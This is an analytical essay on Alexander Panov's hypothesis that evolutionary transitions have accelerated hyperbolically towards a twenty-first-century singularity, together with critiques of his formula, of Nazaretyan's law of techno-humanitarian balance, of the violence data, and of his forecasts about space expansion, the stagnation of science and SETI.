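# Alexander Panov on civilization after the singularity and the end of accelerating growth

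## Why Panov expects acceleration to end

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist at the Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics of Moscow State University, treats the history of life and the history of human societies as one process. He argues that this process has sped up according to a mathematical law for about four billion years, and that the law must break down in the first half of the twenty-first century. His argument belongs to Big History, the study of the past from the early universe to the present as a single story. The word "singularity" in his argument comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a formula gives an infinite value.

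Panov came to the subject through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), on which he teaches a university course, *Проблема поиска внеземного разума* ("The Problem of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence"). In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, he prefers to ask what an advanced civilization would look like and why it might be invisible to us, rather than the usual question of why we see no other civilizations if intelligent life is common (the Fermi paradox). He remarks that a duck hunter should know that ducks like water. Humanity has had advanced technology for only a few decades, so it would be almost impossible to detect another civilization while it is at our stage. Any civilization we detect has probably passed through whatever lies ahead of us. Panov therefore needed a forecast of our own future to know what to search for.

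### Crises and phase transitions

Panov divides the past into phases separated by planet-wide changes, which he calls biospheric revolutions or, borrowing from physics, phase transitions. Each change grows out of a crisis and resolves it. In the oxygen crisis, for example, cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned the microbes that lived without it. Those microbes began to die out, and oxygen-using organisms with more complex cells took their place.

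Panov explains where the replacement comes from using the idea of superfluous diversity, which he shares with his colleague Akop Nazaretyan. At any time there are forms of life or culture that play no important role and bring no visible advantage. When a crisis comes, one of them may happen to suit the new conditions, and it then becomes the leading form of the next phase. By the same logic, a system without such diversity would have no replacement available. Panov's example is science, which in the ancient world was a minor practice beside philosophy, religion and art. It helped to overcome an agrarian crisis in the late Middle Ages and later became a leading factor in the first industrial revolution.

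### Nineteen transitions and a formula

*Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov 2005) lists nineteen transitions, numbered 0 to 18. Panov took the early ones from palaeontology, and for human history he followed the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range.

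| No. | Transition | Date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 930 million |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion of animal forms | 570 million years ago | 335 million |
| 3 | Rise of reptiles | 235 million years ago | 169 million |
| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 42 million |
| 5 | Spread of apes | 24 million years ago | 19.5 million |
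| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million years ago | 2.75 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 1.05 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 years ago | 300,000 |
| 9 | Standardized, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burial of the dead | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 85,000 |
| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic: advanced hunting tools, art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 |
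| 12 | Neolithic revolution: food production | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 5,000 |
| 13 | First cities, states and writing | 4000–3000 BC | 2,750 |
| 14 | Empires, iron, the age of Socrates and Buddha | 750 BC | 1,250 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,000 |
| 16 | Printing, manufacture, first industrial revolution | 1500 | 330 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830 | 120 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | |

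Panov's claim is that the phases shorten by a roughly constant factor. He writes the date of transition number n as

t_n = t* − T/α^n

where T is the length of the whole process (about 4 billion years), α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before, and t* is the date on which the series converges. If the formula is right, the logarithm of the time left before t* falls along a straight line as n rises. Panov fitted such a line to his list and found α = 2.67 ± 0.15.

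2.67 raised to the eighteenth power is about 47.6 million. Dividing 4 billion years by that number leaves about 84 years between transition 18 and t*. Each further transition divides the remaining time by 2.67, leaving 31 years, then 12, then 4. The series has infinitely many transitions, all of them before t*.

To find the rate, solve the formula for n, which gives n = [ln T − ln(t* − t)]/ln α. The number of transitions per year is the slope of this expression:

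dn/dt = 1/[(t* − t) ln α]

Since ln 2.67 is about 0.98, the rate is close to one divided by the number of years left until t*. It is about one transition per 2,000 years when 2,000 years remain, and one per 200 years when 200 remain. The curve is a hyperbola, and the rate becomes infinite at t*, where the formula divides by zero. An exponential curve grows forever but stays finite at every date.

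Panov's fit put t* at 2004, give or take fifteen years. *Post-singular Evolution* repeats that figure and adds that the singularity is really a period, roughly the first half of this century. Belda, writing in Spanish, quotes an article by Panov that gives a later date, 2015, with a margin of 15 to 20 years. Belda dates the article to 1991, which cannot be right because it draws on an observation that Diakonov published in 1994. Panov also first presented his calculations only in November 2003, according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* by the Big History scholar Andrey Korotayev (2018).

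The two estimates overlap, and a small change is enough to move from one to the other. If α stays at 2.67, the time left after any transition is the preceding gap divided by 1.67. The 330 years from 1500 to 1830 then put t* at about 2028, and the 120 years from 1830 to 1950 put it at 2022. The Russian version of Panov's list adds a twentieth transition in 1991, the collapse of the communist bloc together with the globalization of information, and the 41 years before it give 2016. The ancient dates hardly affect t*, because a few decades are negligible beside 66 million years. So the date of the singularity depends almost entirely on which events of the last five centuries one counts as revolutions.

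### What the infinite rate rules out

Nothing can happen infinitely often in a finite time, so a different law must replace this one before t*. Panov derives nothing more than this. In passages that TRANSCEND (2022) gives in English, he writes that his analysis cannot predict the new path and can only show what is impossible.

Even so, Panov claims slightly too much when he lists the continued "exponential acceleration of evolution" among the impossible things, because the mathematics rules out only continued hyperbolic growth. If the rate of transitions doubled every thirty years from now on, evolution would still be accelerating, but the rate would never become infinite. Panov needs a further premise about limits, such as finite resources, to show that acceleration itself must stop, and he has to defend it separately.

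The singularity of evolution also differs from the technological singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. Panov's idea concerns the spacing of past events and does not depend on the existence of computers. He mentions the writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed the technological singularity in 1993, because Vinge arrived at a similar date. Panov discussed machine intelligence separately in a 2018 talk, *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* ("Prospects of Artificial Intelligence and Penrose's Theorem").

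### The crisis of the planetary cycle

Panov's name for the breakdown of the law is also the title of a work he published in Russian in 2005, *Crisis of the Planetary Cycle of Universal History*, which *Self-similar Attractors of the Historical Process* (2023) cites. In an ordinary crisis one phase ends and a shorter one begins, but this crisis ends the whole pattern of ever shorter phases on a single planet, which is why Panov also calls it "a crisis of crises".

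Here Panov goes beyond the formula, because closely spaced transitions imply closely spaced crises only if every transition on the list was an escape from a crisis. He describes some of them that way, as with oxygen, but his entry on the apes describes only a burst of new genera, and his entry on symmetrical stone tools describes only the tools. A reader who sees those transitions as inventions or lucky opportunities can accept the arithmetic without expecting a grand crisis.

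Panov then argues, more boldly, that near the singularity selection shifts from parts of a planet to whole civilizations across the galaxy. In past crises, one part of the planet's life or culture failed and a more flexible part took the lead. Crises near the singularity are global, and Earth has no second civilization to take over. The selection he describes does not depend on civilizations encountering one another. Only those that develop the necessary restraints and survive would help shape a galactic culture, if such a culture is possible at all.

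This is conjecture, and "selection" is a loose word for it. Natural selection works through descendants that inherit what helped their ancestors, whereas civilizations that survive or perish separately, without offspring, are only filtered. Filtering would affect which civilizations a SETI astronomer finds, but it would not improve civilizations over time. Variety within one global civilization is also probably still useful, since such a civilization can contain many institutions and ways of life, any of which might take the lead.

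### How good is the law?

Korotayev, who works at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, had serious doubts about the calculations when he first saw them, and he still has many complaints about how Panov described, chose and dated the events. In 2018 he tested the list with his own method. For each transition he divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate in transitions per year. He plotted these rates against the time remaining before the singularity and fitted a curve of the form C/(t* − t)^β, using least squares to find the best singularity date, t*. For Panov's list he obtained C = 1.886, β = 1.01 and t* = 2027. The curve accounted for 99.91 percent of the variation.

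He then did the same with 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled in Geneva and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made famous. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had not consulted a single source in common. Their lists give the same name and date to only one event, the origin of life. Yet the second curve is almost a copy of the first, with C = 2.054, β = 1.003, a date of 2029 and a fit of 99.89 percent. (Kurzweil called this growth exponential. Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic, and that an exponential curve would have no singularity.)

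These fits are less impressive than they look. If the law were exact, each gap in Panov's list would be 2.67 times the next one. In the table above, the ratio ranges from about 1.1 to about 7. This unevenness almost disappears on a logarithmic scale that runs from decades to billions of years. When each gap is a fair fraction of the time remaining, the rate will be close to one divided by that time, with an exponent near 1. A fit of 99.9 percent therefore shows little more than that the events are spread roughly evenly along a logarithmic scale.

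The events may fit this pattern because evolution accelerates, or because people choose the events, and people know more about the recent past and care more about it. A list that gives similar space to the last million years, the last ten thousand and the last century will converge close to the compiler's own lifetime. Panov concedes that there is no exact method of selection. He offers his list as a hypothesis and says that any date may move by up to 30 percent. Some dates are disputed by more than that. Panov puts fire at 700,000 years ago, while Modis puts it at 325,000. Some of Panov's supporting evidence is also not independent. He notes that Kapitza had found a factor of 2.5 to 3.0 and that Diakonov had also seen history accelerating towards a singularity, but he used their periods for the human part of his list.

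Korotayev replies that two unrelated compilers would be unlikely to arrive at the same curve by accident. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because they could share a bias without sharing a source. His better argument draws on population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot showed that world population from AD 1 to 1958 had followed the same kind of hyperbola, with its singularity on 13 November 2026. Population estimates are rough for early centuries, but they don't require anyone to judge what is important. Korotayev also reports Alexey Fomin's 2018 finding that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one revolution to the next, close to the factor by which the intervals shrank.

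That supports only the human part of the list. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) reports separate work on biology, which fits a similar law, with a constant ratio between successive intervals, to individual branches of the tree of life. Primates, rodents, North American horses and two groups of dinosaurs show statistically significant acceleration. Echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins, show a slowdown, and so do the first steps of rodent evolution. The ratio and the end date can differ from branch to branch. Panov's single series follows whichever group is in the lead, from microbes to reptiles to mammals to people, whereas a series that followed only echinoderms would not approach a singularity.

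Panov also extrapolated the law backwards. Multiplying the first gap, 2.5 billion years, by 2.67 implies that the chemical evolution that preceded life should have taken 6.7 billion years; a fit to the whole line gives 5.5 billion. The geological evidence allows less than 0.2 billion. Panov proposes that the chemistry began about 10 billion years ago on planets of older stars and that life later travelled to Earth. The announcement of a lecture on *SCALING LAWS IN BIOLOGICAL EVOLUTION* places such conclusions "on the borderline of science fiction". A simpler explanation is that the law holds only over a limited range. If it did not hold before life began, it can plausibly fail again, as Panov forecasts, but it also looks less like a law of nature. He warned in the same paper that the formula only describes the data and cannot support serious predictions about the far future.

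### Has the slowdown begun?

World population growth departed in the early 1970s from von Foerster's hyperbola, which gives an infinite population in November 2026. It has since been bending into a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off. Korotayev expects the same of evolution as a whole. He reads the singularity as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change falls for a long time, and he thinks this slowdown began some decades before the calculated date. He cites, among others, the physicist David LePoire, who attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the cost of looking after the environment.

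Panov is closer to this view than the phrase "crisis of crises" suggests. According to Nazaretyan, as quoted in TRANSCEND, Panov is inclined to expect a logistic curve that smoothly levels off. In the model Malkov presents in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution* (2020), a major innovation opens new room for growth. Growth then speeds up further growth and looks hyperbolic for a while, until it meets resistance and development slows until the next breakthrough. The date of the singularity marks the end of one such burst. If Malkov is right, acceleration has ended many times before and may well start again, which would make the present turning point far less special than Panov believes.

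The comparison with population also has a weakness. Fomin found one more transition for each multiplication of the population by about 2.7. If that relation still holds, transitions will stop when the population stops growing. But during the hyperbolic era, the rate of transitions was also proportional to population. If that relation holds instead, transitions will continue at a steady pace when the population is constant. The two relations agree only while growth is hyperbolic, so data from before the 1970s cannot be used to determine which one holds now.

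The slowdown is hard to confirm directly from recent history. If Panov's law had held with t* in 2027, transitions on the scale of the Neolithic revolution would have been due around 1996, 2015, 2023 and 2025, and at ever shorter intervals after that. Most people would say that this did not happen, but a defender of the law could nominate the World Wide Web for the first date and large language models for the third. Such a claim is hard to disprove without a rule for selecting transitions.

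Recent work has not settled the matter. In a Russian article on the threshold of the technological singularity, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level artificial intelligence by 2027–2029 close to one and expect a fundamental change in the mechanism of human evolution. This is hard to reconcile with the long slowdown that Korotayev predicted in 2018 from pre-2018 evidence, although a new mechanism could in principle run slower as well as faster. Researchers are also still looking for a better rule of selection. Korotayev (2026), in a chapter on human evolution, draws the borders between epochs at jumps in complexity. A measure of complexity that did not depend on the compiler's judgment would allow a real test of whether the jumps are still getting closer together in time. In the introduction to the same volume, LePoire, Grinin and Korotayev (2026) acknowledge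 major gaps in how researchers define and measure complexity.

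## Collapse or restraint: what survival requires

Panov's formula shows only that the old pattern must end. To describe what follows, he asks what a civilization must be like to survive the change. His answer, set out in English in 2015, is that it must have built restraints strong enough to control its own technology, and that a civilization that fails to build them degrades or perishes.

Panov describes the collapse only briefly. In his 2019 obituary of Nazaretyan, he names two routes to self-destruction, war and ecological catastrophe. Nazaretyan (2018), in *The Polyfurcation Century*, thinks the decline could take from several days to thousands of years and would leave Earth as lifeless as the Moon. Panov's argument doesn't depend on so extreme an outcome, but it leaves out a middle case, in which a civilization loses much of its population, rebuilds, and meets the same crisis again some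 centuries later.

Panov argues that if civilizations exist beyond the singularity, they must have quickly developed strong restraints while passing through it. He says nobody knows whether humanity's restraints are developing quickly or deeply enough. He does not claim that restraint guarantees survival, since a well-restrained civilization could still die of something else.

### The four requirements

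Panov lists four things a surviving civilization must have achieved. Belda quotes nearly the same list from a lecture Panov gave in 2006, so this part of his thinking changed little over the following decade.

The first requirement for survival is an effective way to deter aggression. Panov expects irreplaceable resources to run short, giving people more to fight over, while weapons become more deadly. Because of the same shortage, the second requirement is to limit material consumption and use resources efficiently.

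Third, it must overcome the self-interest of states and corporations and learn to think in terms of the whole planet, because no single country can solve a global crisis. Panov cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, as an example of progress, but it is a poor one. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about half since 1997. A better example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

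Fourth, concern for the environment must become what Panov calls a social instinct. He presumably means that people would protect nature as a matter of course, without being forced to or calculating the costs.

Nazaretyan gives a reason to think the third requirement is the hardest. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017) argues that tribes, nations and religions have always united their members through shared hostility to outsiders, but a united planet would have no outsiders. He sees a precedent for cooperation without a common enemy in the nuclear agreements of the 1960s, when rival powers worked together against an impersonal danger. But he suspects that human minds may need an enemy to cooperate for long, and if so, the third requirement may be impossible to meet.

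### Humanism with prisons, extended to the cosmos

Panov calls the growth of these restraints "humanization". By humanism he means any cultural restriction on destructive technology, including ethics, criminal law, fines and prison. He explains this broad definition with an account of how such restrictions began. Early humans had no claws or fangs, so when they picked up stone tools they had no matching inhibition against killing one another. Especially aggressive groups may have left no descendants, while the others developed a ban on murder, first through genetic selection and later through culture. On this view, people had to develop morality to protect themselves from their own weapons, and courts can serve the same purpose as conscience.

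Such a broad definition creates two problems. If humanism is anything that keeps technology from destroying a civilization, the claim that all survivors are humanistic is nearly true by definition. The four requirements give the claim some content, but a harsh world government could meet all four. By suppressing every risky activity, it would probably also destroy much of the superfluous diversity that Panov thinks a civilization needs in a crisis.

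Panov then extends the argument beyond Earth with the idea of exo-humanism. A civilization that has learned restraint at home, he says, could not be crudely aggressive elsewhere, so its restraints would also protect other planets and civilizations. He finds early signs of this in the sterilization of spacecraft bound for Mars, and in the decision to destroy the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere in 2003 so that microbes from Earth could not reach the moon Europa. He also cites the dispute over Deep Impact, the NASA mission that fired a projectile into the comet Tempel 1. Marina Bai sued NASA in a Moscow court for moral damages, arguing that the mission upset the balance of natural forces in the universe. The court rejected the claim, but Panov reports that many professional astronomers sympathized with the objection.

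These examples are weaker than he suggests. Sterilizing a probe also protects the scientists' experiment, since a microbe carried from Earth could be mistaken for a Martian one. NASA went ahead with Deep Impact, and in 2022 it met little opposition when it deliberately struck the small asteroid Dimorphos to test a defence against impacts.

Restraint at home has not always led to restraint abroad. In a note to his 2017 paper, Nazaretyan points out that Europe was relatively peaceful between 1648 and 1914 because the rest of the world served as an outlet for its aggression. European societies became more orderly internally while they conquered other continents. A planetary civilization might likewise be gentle with its own members and indifferent to everyone else.

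### Nazaretyan's law

Panov's belief that restraint can keep up with technology rests on what Nazaretyan called the law of techno-humanitarian balance. Under this law, a society with more powerful tools and weapons needs better cultural restraints to survive. Nazaretyan expresses this as the ratio of the quality of cultural regulation (R) to technological potential (T). The larger the ratio, the safer the society is from catastrophes of its own making. But if R far exceeds T, the society becomes so stable that it stagnates, and Nazaretyan gives medieval China as an example.

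A society with better tools can withstand droughts and invaders more easily, but it is more exposed to a bad decision by a leader or a violent act by a small group. Nazaretyan worries that dangerous knowledge is becoming easier to obtain and slipping out of governments' control. That would make the first of Panov's requirements harder to meet, because treaties between states do little to restrain individuals.

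Nazaretyan also explains why the balance tends to fail. New power brings easy victories, which produce euphoria and an appetite for more "small victorious wars". Strong emotion simplifies people's picture of the world, so they make decisions more impulsively. R therefore falls just as T is rising. A crisis follows, and history continues through the societies that adjust in time.

His main evidence is the bloodshed ratio, the average number of killings per year, including those from wars, political repression and everyday murder, divided by the population. Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, reports that "rough calculations" show the ratio falling very unevenly over thousands of years, even as weapons improved and people came to live closer together. For 2000 to 2010 he counts about 500,000 violent deaths a year in a population of nearly seven billion, or about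 7 per 100,000 people, which he considers a record low.

Panov adopts the law and concludes in the obituary that civilization will last as long as the law holds across the whole Earth. Local societies that broke it have dropped out of evolution many times. In 2015 he listed recent signs of the law, including the fall of the bloodiest regimes of the twentieth century, those of Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot, and their replacement by milder ones.

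### Has violence really declined?

The early part of the record is the least certain. Nazaretyan begins with *Homo habilis* crushing one another's skulls with stone choppers. Vision of Humanity's *Why we kill and why we might not need to* instead describes a nonviolent hunter-gatherer culture whose harmony broke down in the late Neolithic. If that is right, the long decline has no violent starting point. Later figures are rough too. Nazaretyan cites Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion at 60 to 100 million. That 40 million range equals eighty years of killing at the rate he gives for 2000 to 2010.

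Even where the figures are good, a quiet period of several decades reveals little about the underlying danger, because a few enormous wars account for most deaths in war. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that the relative peace among states since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

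The bloodshed ratio is especially misleading for Panov's purpose because it counts only the deaths that occurred and omits those that nearly did. If a nuclear war killed a billion people, it would equal 2,000 years of all other killing at 500,000 violent deaths a year. One such war every 2,000 years would therefore double the long-run average, yet nearly every century would look as peaceful as the present one.

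Recent conflicts have interrupted the decline without reversing it. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 200,000 deaths from organized violence in 2022, largely because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, and about 160,000 in 2024. It counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records begin in 1946. Adding roughly 450,000 homicides a year, the order of magnitude the United Nations reports, gives 8 or 9 violent deaths per 100,000 people for 2022 and between 7 and 8 for 2024. Those figures are close to Nazaretyan's for the 2000s, although the counting methods differ and none of the totals includes deaths from hunger or disease caused by war.

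Nazaretyan himself had lost confidence by then. He wrote in 2017 that things had worsened since 2011. He had once agreed with the astronomer Martin Rees that civilization had an even chance of surviving the century, but he now thought that too optimistic.

The wars are also evidence about whether restraint is catching up with technology. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Two Deeply Troubling Trends From Ukraine's Year of War*, describe the human cost when military interests override humanitarian ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that targeting is more automated than ever on battlefields from Ukraine to Gaza. Rozov (2023), in *Overcoming the Social-Evolutionary Paradox of Violence*, argues more generally that organized violence has steadily grown in scale and efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with moral progress. Nazaretyan could reply that restraint always lags and then catches up.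 But his law doesn't limit how long the lag can last, so almost any amount of violence is compatible with it until civilization ends.

An article in Time instead attributes whatever decline in violence has occurred to the growth of human groups from families to states. Groups are mostly peaceful inside, so larger groups mean less violence for most people. This explanation supports Panov's call for planetary thinking, but it doesn't link restraint to weapons, as his argument requires. If violence fell because states grew, it won't necessarily keep falling as weapons improve.

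The most serious difficulty is survivorship bias. Only surviving civilizations can study their own history, so they will always find that their restraints have been sufficient so far. Suppose a hundred planets each face an even chance of nuclear war, and about fifty escape by luck. Historians on those fifty would find a record of successful restraint and might call it a law, but the record would not help them predict whether they would survive the next danger.

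Local societies offer a better test, because archaeologists can study the ones that failed. Researchers would have to measure R without knowing which societies survived, since inferring weak restraint from the collapse itself would be circular. Without such a measure, the law is best read as a condition for survival, which is all that Panov's conditional claim requires. It gives no reason to expect that humanity will meet the condition.

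### Why space comes too late

Panov doesn't think civilization can avoid limits on consumption by leaving the planet. He calls visions of billions of people living in space towns "quite groundless", and gives three reasons. The crisis is due within decades, which is too soon to settle space. A civilization cannot accumulate enough resources in that time to make even traffic to low orbit cheap, clean and frequent. And exo-humanism would turn the public against large engineering projects on other worlds.

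He supports this with the failed forecasts of the 1970s. The engineer Krafft Ehricke expected a space station for 25 to 100 people after 1985. Another forecast was for a solar power station in stationary orbit that would weigh 9,570 tonnes and produce 5 million kilowatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors. Panov says that the forecasters had assumed the pace of the mid-twentieth century would continue, and that "a sharp decline in space activities has already occurred".

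This was a fair description of the early 2000s, when there were about 55 orbital launches a year, against well over 100 at the height of the Cold War, but it is now out of date. In 2025 there were more than 300 launches, over twice the Cold War peak. Costs have fallen even more. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, estimated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle had cost about $54,500 per kilogram carried to low orbit. By 2025 the list price of a flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket was about $70 million, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per kilogram. Lifting the solar power station to low orbit would have cost about $520 billion on the Shuttle and would cost $30–40 billion on a Falcon 9. Moving it up to stationary orbit would add to both figures.

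Panov was wrong to treat the decline as lasting, and his second reason is weaker than it was, but his conclusion still holds for the next few decades. SpaceX made about half of the launches in 2025, and most of those carried communications satellites that serve people on Earth. The International Space Station normally has a crew of seven, far fewer than Ehricke expected. If every rocket launched in 2025 had carried a hundred settlers, about 30,000 people would have left Earth, while the world's population grew by about 70 million. More resources would not help for long either. Consumption that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, so a second planet as rich as Earth would allow only 35 more years of growth.

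Panov's objection to space expansion concerns timing more than physics. In slides on a starship powered by a tiny black hole, Panov (2010) imagined a plant of about ten billion tonnes in low orbit around the Sun, and noted that the Solar System's natural resources would not be the limit. According to Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Panov's 2020 chapter on the post-singular future includes migration and colonization. In Panov's view, a civilization first stabilizes at home, and only after a considerable time might it have enough to spare for expansion. But he expects an exo-humanistic public to object to projects like the orbital plant, so later expansion would require looser ethics or a gentler method of engineering.

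### What could still grow

Panov calls the stable period intensive development. The civilization makes better use of Earth's resources instead of using ever more of them. Its energy supply would be modest, so it would have to send radio or laser messages to other stars in narrow beams. Material consumption would be limited, and spending on science would at best hold steady. Panov does not list population among his requirements, but it would also have to stop growing, or each person's share of the resources would shrink.

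Efficiency, knowledge, art and the quality of institutions could still improve. If a civilization used a fixed supply of energy 1 percent more efficiently each year, it would get twice as much from it after 70 years. Such gains cannot continue forever, because moving a load or smelting a metal physically requires a minimum amount of energy. In the long run, growth would have to come from things that need little extra matter or energy, such as new ideas.

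Nazaretyan is less hopeful about civilizations that stop expanding. In one outcome he describes, people move most of their activity into virtual reality during a long pause. He expects such a civilization to decline eventually, however comfortable it is. Panov's stable civilization would avoid this decline only if it kept developing in some other way, most obviously by gaining knowledge. But Panov also expects science, which has supplied most new knowledge for several centuries, to lose its leading role.

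## Stagnation of science and the search for a way out

Panov took his forecast about science from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In *Summa Technologiae*, written in 1963, Lem argued that science could not keep growing exponentially for much longer. He pictured science as a channel that carries information from nature to civilization, with a capacity that depends on the number of scientists. When a society can no longer add enough scientists, it reaches what Lem called the information crisis, which he expected between 1990 and 2030.

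Panov writes that the numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries were then doubling every 10 to 15 years. Lem wrote that at this rate everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Panov notes that the real number of scientists is far lower and that growth has slowed. He concludes that Lem's general forecast seems to be coming true.

Lem's figure would have been wrong even without a slowdown. Doubling every ten years multiplies a number by 32 in fifty years, so about one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist in 1963. The *UNESCO Science Report* (2021) counted the equivalent of 8.85 million full-time researchers in 2018, or about one person in 860. Growth has slowed since Lem's day, but the number still rose by 13.7 percent in the four years to 2018, a pace that doubles it in about 22 years.

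### How research could shrink

Panov expects a contraction after the growth ends. In 2009 he published a mathematical model of it in Russian, in *Science as a Phenomenon of Evolution*. The mechanism is a feedback loop. Problems become more complex, so each new result costs more, even with better tools such as computer simulation. A civilization with limited resources can at best hold its spending on science steady, so discoveries come more slowly. The public then loses interest, governments cut funding, and discoveries slow further. Panov thinks this could happen too fast for many of the people involved to understand it.

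Whether the loop ends in collapse depends on how strongly funding responds to a fall in discoveries. Suppose discoveries fall by 10 percentage points, and each fall leads to another half as large. The total approaches 20 points, so science ends up smaller but stable. It collapses only if each fall is at least as large as the one before. Panov did not estimate how strongly funding responds in his 2015 account, so he showed that a collapse is possible but not that it is likely.

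Panov names three groups of causes that could start the decline: limited resources, which he considers the most important, ethical limits, and the exhaustion of fields of research. Modern research often needs large teams and very expensive equipment. In 1993 the United States cancelled its Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, partway through construction. But Europe later built the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Panov's loop requires funding to fall, but UNESCO found that world spending on research rose by 19 percent between 2014 and 2018.

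Panov's examples of ethical limits are the opposition to human cloning, genetically modified products and nuclear power. A newer example that fits his argument is the warning 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules and might escape the immune system. Such limits can also redirect research without stopping it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned adult mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which offered a way to avoid much of the dispute over using embryos.

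Panov sees no serious grounds for thinking that science is running out of things to discover, but he worries that many people might believe it, for instance after reading John Horgan's *The End of Science* (1996). If voters think fundamental physics is finished, they may become less willing to fund any science, and this false belief could start the loop.

### Why science would lose its lead

Panov defines science as knowledge gained through reproducible experiments and deduction, and regards it as one of several ways of understanding the world. Philosophy, religion and art held the leading role before science and survived in smaller ones. He expects the same to happen to science, probably within the coming centuries. He doubts that an older method could lead again, so the replacement would have to come from something marginal today, part of what he calls superfluous diversity. If nothing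 replaced science, he thinks its troubles would spread to the rest of culture as people came to feel that civilization had reached a dead end.

This forecast rests on very few precedents, and Panov grants that such reasoning can suggest a hypothesis but not prove it. The precedents also differ from the case he describes. Philosophy and religion lost influence partly because science answered some of their questions better, whereas Panov expects science to lose influence mainly because it becomes expensive. An expensive method can keep its lead if nothing else works as well.

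Panov still argues that society should support science as much as possible, because it will need scientific knowledge to overcome the other crises of the singularity.

### Papers and discoveries

Economists have found good evidence that scientific and technological results require increasing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the rate of technological improvement by the number of researchers working on it. They found that this productivity halves about every 13 years in the United States. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years and the number of researchers stayed constant, the rate of improvement would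 fall to about 7 percent of its starting level in fifty years.

The result depends on measuring improvement in percentages. A doubling today adds billions of transistors to a chip, while a doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand. Researchers who added the same number of transistors each year would appear less and less productive on this measure.

Other researchers have studied whether new papers change the direction of their fields. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) rated a paper as more disruptive when later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on. Average disruptiveness fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the fall to reference lists missing from the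 database, which make papers look highly disruptive and are more common among older papers.

Meanwhile, the number of papers has risen sharply. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the monthly figure two years earlier. In its October statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". It called its new limit of two papers a month per submitter a stopgap in response to AI.

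The number of papers is growing at least five times as fast as in the period that alarmed Lem, but it is a poor measure of discoveries, since a researcher who splits one result into four papers has still made only one discovery. AI has made papers easier to write, but experts still need time to check them. If the number of papers doubles and the number of expert readers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention. That looks more like Lem's overloaded channel than Panov's loop, in which the flow of results shrinks. We also cannot assume that real discoveries are declining overall, given how many long-open mathematical problems AI systems solved in 2026.

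### Messages from other civilizations

Panov thinks there are many possible ways out of the information crisis, but he works out only one in detail, which is contact with other civilizations. A civilization whose research had slowed could learn from messages that others had already sent, without waiting for a reply. Discovering even one such message would show that a civilization can have a future beyond this crisis, and it might comfort people who felt shut in on one planet, even if no one could read it.

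The scheme fails if everyone listens and nobody transmits. Panov expects surviving civilizations to transmit because their exo-humanism would make them want to help others. They would also relay what they had received, including records of civilizations that no longer exist. If there were enough of them, almost every message would reach at least one other civilization that would pass it on, and information could outlast its creators indefinitely. Panov calls this shared store the galactic cultural field. Eventually it would hold more than anyone could relay, so civilizations would have to choose what to pass on, and he expects the field to start evolving by its own laws.

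Something like natural selection could act on relayed messages because, unlike isolated civilizations, they leave copies. But it would favour the messages civilizations most liked to pass on, which might not be the most accurate or useful.

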